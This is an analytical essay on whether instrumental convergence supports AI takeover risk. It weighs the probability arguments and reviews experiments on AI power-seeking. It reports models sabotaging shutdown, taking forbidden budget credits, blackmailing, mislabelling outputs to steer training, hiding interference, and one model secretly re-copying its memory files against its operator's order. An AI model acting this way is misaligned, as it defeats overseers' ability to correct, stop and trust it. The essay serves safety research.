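Thorstad argues that avoiding shutdown is the wrong conclusion to prove. Resisting shutdown would make a system harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the system would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but Thorstad finds no extended argument for this, and he is right that the theorems leave this step open. Still, avoiding shutdown can itself be a motive for taking power, and Thorstad accepts that the argument would succeed if agents saw humanity's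 complete disempowerment as necessary to prevent shutdown. Whether they would act on that motive depends on how likely people are to shut them down, how much they would lose if that happened, and whether something less drastic, such as hiding a copy of themselves, would be enough.

Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. He then adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and helping has the highest value in only six of them. Adding these crimes raises the share of variants that favour a crime from 50% to 75%, but it hardly changes his chance of having become a criminal, because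 people don't acquire their values by anything like a shuffle.

The gain in this example is large, since a variant of Thorstad that valued murder at 1 and helping at −500 would have a very strong motive to murder. But the fact that most variants would have a motive doesn't make the crime likely, because Thorstad has other values, which his upbringing made far more probable than the alternatives. Whether training does the same for AI systems is an empirical question. Thorstad is confident that a superintelligent system with an imperfect capacity for moral learning would conclude that it should shut itself down rather than disempower humanity, but a system could reach that conclusion without caring about it.

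### Would a few systems be enough?

Defenders of the risk argument can reply that they don't need to know what most systems would do. In a 2025 response to Thorstad's working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Tarsney holds that exact probabilities are in one sense unimportant, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is worrying enough. He reconstructs the risk argument as the modest claim that if agents pursue power by default and are difficult to align, then nobody should be extremely confident, before deploying a new one, that it won't pursue power.

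He is right that people should worry about probabilities far below certainty, and critics sometimes write as though an unproven risk were a small one. But the 50% has to be the probability of something dangerous. An agent could tend to take power when it risks nothing by doing so, yet almost never take a risk to get it. In the toy model, 99% of goals favoured a seizure that couldn't fail, but for an agent with 100 benign outcomes to choose from, only 0.003% favoured a seizure with a 90% chance of success.

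Cappelen and colleagues question whether a takeover attempt would be risky for an AI. Nation-states keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the others can inflict, and it isn't clear that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. This is in effect the easy-takeover premise of the classic argument. They add that alignment may have to hold for thousands of years, and that over such a period even nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. This second point matters even if attempts are rare, because a 1% chance of catastrophe per century, independent from one century to the next, adds up to 26% over 3,000 years.

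A related reply starts from the number of systems. Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking, as Thorstad reproduces it, is that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, so it is a stronger claim than Carlsmith's premise requires. Suppose that only 1% of AI systems have enough to gain that they would attempt to seize power under the conditions they actually face. If there are 300 independent systems, the chance that at least one of them is so motivated is

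1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This is a good answer to anyone who infers safety from the fact that most systems would behave well. But if 99% of systems have no sufficient reason to seize power, the argument no longer relies on most goals providing one, and a theorem about most goals doesn't support the 1% figure. That figure is the share of systems with sufficient reason to seize power at a given level of risk, so estimating it requires knowing how much each system would gain. Attempts may also fail. If each has a one in ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 300 systems tries and succeeds is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%.

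The calculation also treats the 300 systems as independent draws. But copies of one model have the same learned parameters, so if one copy has a dangerous goal, the others have it too, and 300 copies count as only one draw. The following table keeps the number of systems at 300 and the chance for each model at 1%.

| How the 300 systems are made up | Chance that at least one is strongly motivated | Average number of such systems, if there are any |
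|---|---|---|
| 300 independent models, one copy each | 95% | 3 |
| 30 independent models, 10 copies each | 26% | 12 |
| 10 independent models, 30 copies each | 10% | 31 |
| One model, 300 copies | 1% | 300 |

Models from different developers may not be independent either, since developers can use similar data and methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the usual training methods have a flaw that makes one model in ten strongly motivated, and that otherwise no model is. Each model's chance of being strongly motivated is still 1% on average, but the chance that at least one of 300 models is strongly motivated is only about 10%.

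Dependence between systems lowers the chance that anything goes wrong, but when something does, more goes wrong at once. Three hundred copies of one system may also cooperate more easily than three unrelated systems would.

Copies with the same goals also work in different situations. Suppose a model would attempt to seize power in only one task out of 10,000, perhaps because it is rarely unsupervised with access to something valuable. If 300 copies do 100 tasks each, and the tasks are independent, there is again a 95% chance that at least one copy encounters such a task. Carlsmith's distinction between possible and actual inputs matters so much because a model receives more of its possible inputs as people give it more work.

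### The argument with its missing premise

With a premise about net gain written in, the argument from convergence to catastrophe goes as follows:

1. People will deploy AI systems that can plan and that understand how power would help them.
2. Having more power would be useful for a wide range of the final goals that these systems might have.
3. For at least one of these systems, in a situation that it actually meets, attempting to seize power over humanity is worth more than the best benign alternative, after allowing for the chance and consequences of failure and for everything the system would dislike doing. In symbols, q(S − I) + (1 − q)F > B.
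4. At least one such system will recognise this and make the attempt.
5. At least one of these attempts will succeed and permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom, Carlsmith and Dung all skip the premise about net gain, at the words "implying", "other things equal" and "because" respectively. With that premise in place, the argument doesn't strictly need the claim about a wide range of goals, since a single system with a very unusual goal could satisfy the inequality. Convergence is still relevant as evidence. If nearly every goal would benefit from power, developers can't make a system safe merely by avoiding a few dangerous goals, and have to make sure something outweighs the benefit.

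Evidence that a takeover would be easy, by many routes, would support the premise about net gain for the widest range of systems. The inequality then reduces to S − I > B, which even a slightly ambitious system satisfies if it finds a route it doesn't object to. If takeovers will be difficult, the premise needs evidence about the systems themselves. It would gain support if training tended to produce goals that more resources would keep advancing over long periods, and if people left systems with such goals very little to gain peacefully. It would also gain support if systems that refuse a harmful plan in conversation carried it out when they had a real opportunity and thought nobody was watching.

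The most direct evidence would come from choices in which a system must risk or give up something to gain power. If it takes extra access to computers when it has nothing to lose, that shows only that its gain is above zero. If it knowingly accepts a 20% risk of failure to get the same access, its break-even chance of success is at most 80%.

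## What experiments show about the strength of the incentive

Accepting one gamble only sets an upper limit on an agent's break-even chance. To narrow it down, an experimenter could keep the agent's task and the extra power on offer the same, and lower the chance of success each time until the agent stopped trying. If it tried at an 80% chance of success but not at 70%, its break-even chance would lie between the two.

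Experimenters can also vary the other terms in the inequality q(S − I) + (1 − q)F > B. They can forbid the act, which raises I for an agent that cares about rules. They can make failure worse for the agent, which lowers F, or provide a better honest way to do the task, which raises B. The incentive is stronger if it takes larger changes to stop the behaviour.

Most experiments only count how often a behaviour occurs. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study of seven leading models, in scenarios where a poor performance review might get another AI agent shut down. All seven protected other models at significant rates, but these rates don't show how much they would have given up to do so. Suppose two models each disable an off switch in half of the runs where doing so carries no risk. One stops if there is a 1% risk of losing its work, while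 the other carries on until the risk reaches 60%. Counting only the risk-free runs would show no difference between them.

### Two agents in a maze

Researchers can measure the gains from seeking power directly in simulations, because they choose the agents' goals. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo did this in a 2022 series of posts that includes *Instrumental convergence* (not the wiki article of the same name discussed earlier). They placed two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system, in a small maze with 31 open cells. They first trained the human agent on each of many randomly drawn reward functions, then froze its behaviour and trained the AI agent against it, also with random rewards. The human agent never adapts to the AI agent, which reflects an assumption that AI systems will learn much faster than people.

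For each of the 961 combinations of positions, they calculated both agents' POWER, which is how well an agent can do on average over many reward functions. The two agents' goals were unrelated, but their POWER was negatively correlated, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo varied how far ahead the agents planned and whether they could occupy the same cell:

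| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted agents (discount rate 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted agents (discount rate 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When short-sighted agents can't share a cell, they block each other's way if they stand side by side. Both do better by keeping apart, and this common interest makes the correlation less negative. A far-sighted AI agent can also use the rule to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER is highest where it can do this. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above 0.9.

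The correlations measure how consistently the agents' interests conflict, not how much either agent has at stake. They would be the same if every difference in POWER were a thousand times smaller. In one example with short-sighted agents that can share a cell, the human agent's POWER is 0.680 when the AI agent stands in a corridor and 0.653 when it stands at a junction. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so the human agent gains only 0.027 on average by keeping the AI agent out of the junction. To achieve this, a human agent that didn't yet know its own goal would accept at most about a 4% risk of ending up with nothing (0.027/0.680 ≈ 0.04). It may gain much more under some goals, but we can't tell from the averages how many.

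### Shutdown during a maths test

Nobody can set a language model's goals that precisely, so experimenters usually give it a task and see what it will do to finish it. Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer they were running on. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and OpenAI's o3 did so frequently.

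Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment that varied the instructions. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 times under each of five conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Instructions tell the model to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
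| Instructions also give shutdown priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, but the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to save results or submit answers early, so the first figure doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs. With the clearest instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, never tried to avoid shutdown in about 500 runs each.

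BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* reports a small replication in Palisade's environment, with 100 runs of o4-mini per condition. With Palisade's instructions, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It did not resist in any run with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

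These results suggest that the incentive to avoid shutdown was weak. Clear instructions removed it, even when the models faced replacement. With no failures to comply in 1,000 runs, the true rate of non-compliance under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. The models also did not resist shutdown once they had finished their work, just as the coffee robot has no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee if that was its only goal. So where models did resist, a modest task seems to have been enough to cause it.

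Google DeepMind explains the resistance as confusion about which of the user's two requests mattered more, finishing the problems or allowing shutdown. A commenter objected that the model may have understood that avoiding shutdown would be useful, but given this less weight than an explicit instruction. On this view, finding an instruction that overrides such reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning is absent, and researchers should measure how strong it is. One of the researchers replied that following instructions and trying to finish the current task were enough to explain the results, without a general tendency towards self-preservation.

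The commenter's view fits a point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals but be outweighed by the others. *The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly describes an instruction as just one more consideration that a model weighs. But BlueDot notes that Palisade saw more resistance when it put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt than when the user gave it. That is hard to explain by weight alone, because the system prompt's standing instructions outrank a user's messages.

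Making the task more important while keeping the clear instructions could help decide between these explanations. If the instructions only removed a misunderstanding, the change should have no effect. If they outweighed a real incentive, a sufficiently important task should bring the resistance back. BlueDot suggests this experiment for future work. Google DeepMind's researchers raised the stakes for the model's own survival but kept the same maths problems as its task.

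Many of the models also seem to have suspected a test. In 89% of the runs where Gemini disobeyed an advance instruction to allow shutdown, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may behave differently in a real shutdown.

### A forbidden shortcut at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to measuring the strength of the incentive. It tests models on seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one, a model has to keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Shortcuts in other tasks include disabling a scheduled shutdown and using an account with higher priority.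 Some shortcuts are standard examples of convergent behaviour, while others are just useful ways of breaking a rule.

Ten models each attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition. The scoring found shortcuts in 86 runs, about 5%. The paper reports 4 such runs for the baseline and 37 for the blocked route, and the other percentages below follow from the reported differences and total.

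| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route works | 1.9% |
| As baseline, with monitoring | 2.9% |
| As baseline, but with vague rules | 6.7% |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 1.4% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and the official route works | 8.1% |
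| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route doesn't work | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route had the largest effect. When that route worked, models completed almost 99% of the tasks, so the shortcut could help very little. When it was blocked, the shortcut might be the only way to finish, and models took it about nine times as often. They still did not take it in more than four fifths of these runs. Presumably they often prioritised the rule over finishing, although some models may not have found a shortcut that worked.

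Models also seldom took the shortcut when the rules allowed it, and almost never took it when it was useless. We would expect this if they were responding to a small gain and had no general attraction to extra resources or control.

Making success critical may have had no effect because the official route was still open, so a more important task raised the value of both routes. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1, the official route succeeds 99% of the time and the shortcut always works. The model then gains 0.01 by taking the shortcut. If the task becomes ten times as important, the gain is still only 0.1, which even a mild dislike of breaking rules could outweigh. If the official route is blocked, the same change raises the gain from 1 to 10. Combining critical stakes with a blocked route would therefore be a much better test, but none of the eight conditions did so.

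Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in about 17% of their runs, while the other eight models did so in 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. In one blocked version of the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

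In a follow-up on three of the tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report problems instead of breaking rules, stating the specific rule in the prompt, and letting them complete the task by formally reporting that they were stuck. In terms of the inequality, the first two changes strengthen the inhibition, while the third improves the best benign alternative. The samples are too small to tell which change works best, but the results suggest that these models' motives for taking the shortcut were often weak enough for a simple measure to overcome.

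Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues later had other AI models review the 86 recorded shortcuts. The review supported 83 of them, and in 74 of these the model had tried the official route first. They found only 11 runs in which a model clearly mentioned that it might be in a test, although a model could suspect this without writing it down.

### Changing only the consequence

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reported that models in simulated workplaces would sometimes blackmail a user to avoid shutdown. In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models in new scenarios. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a training experiment it objected to in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The researchers warn that such rates are only rough, because they searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted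 those scenarios to particular models.

They also ran a more controlled experiment in which models judged whether another AI system had followed its operator's instructions. That system had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what the judges believed would happen to the labels. In the standard version, "non-compliant" labels would help train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, "compliant" labels would be used to discourage the behaviour they described.

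Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts in the standard version, but in 16.7% when the consequence was reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. Nothing else had changed, so the judges were responding to how their labels would affect training. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the models to be trained as future versions of itself, which is close to the goal preservation on Bostrom's list.

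The researchers then let the judges decline to give a label. With this option, wrong labels in the standard version fell to 4.4% for Mythos Preview and 16.7% for Opus 4.8. Giving the judges a better honest alternative removed most of the dishonest behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much they would have risked to give a wrong label, because there was no penalty for it.

Part of the effect may also come from disagreement about what "compliant" means, since some judges reasoned that a system that refuses a harmful request is obeying its developer's rules. A stricter definition reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, even without an explicit option to decline. The scenarios also involved values that Claude models often defend, such as opposition to mass surveillance. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%, but they might have reacted more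 strongly to scenarios chosen with them in mind.

Another of the simulations shows that clear instructions don't always stop a model from trying to preserve itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as an autonomous agent with instructions to accept shutdown gracefully. When its operator began winding down its work, it copied its memory files to a public site. The operator told it to remove the copy, so it removed the visible request for readers to save the files and secretly made another copy elsewhere. This is a single case, but it suggests that models may not comply as perfectly as they did in the maths test when they can preserve themselves easily and out of sight.

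Models that suspect they are being tested can look safer as well as more dangerous. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

### From small tasks to a takeover

All these experiments offer the models small prizes. If a model refuses to break a rule to finish a budget task, that shows it gives more weight to the rule than to the task. Suppose it values finishing the task at 1 and keeping the rule at 2. It will refuse, but it would break the same rule for a prize worth 1,000. The experiment can't distinguish this model from one that would never break the rule. The same problem arose with the agent that had one modest goal and one unlimited one.

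A model may break the rule only to finish its task, in which case controlling the world would be of little use to it once it had the credits. The experiments show that some current models will take forbidden resources or interfere with controls in pursuit of ordinary goals. They don't measure how much a successful takeover would advance any of these models' goals, or how much a failed one would set them back.

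Nobody can safely measure the incentive by giving a system a real chance of taking over, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise a fake one. *The Law of Stop* points out that there are no real-world base rates either. But experimenters could learn more from small-stakes tests by varying the risk involved. For example, they could give a model a shortcut with a known chance of failing and destroying all its completed work, then raise that chance until the model went back to the official route. If the model gave up the shortcut at a 2% risk, the gain would be small compared with what it already had, whereas still taking it at a 50% risk would show a strong incentive. Simply counting how often models took the shortcut might not reveal this difference.
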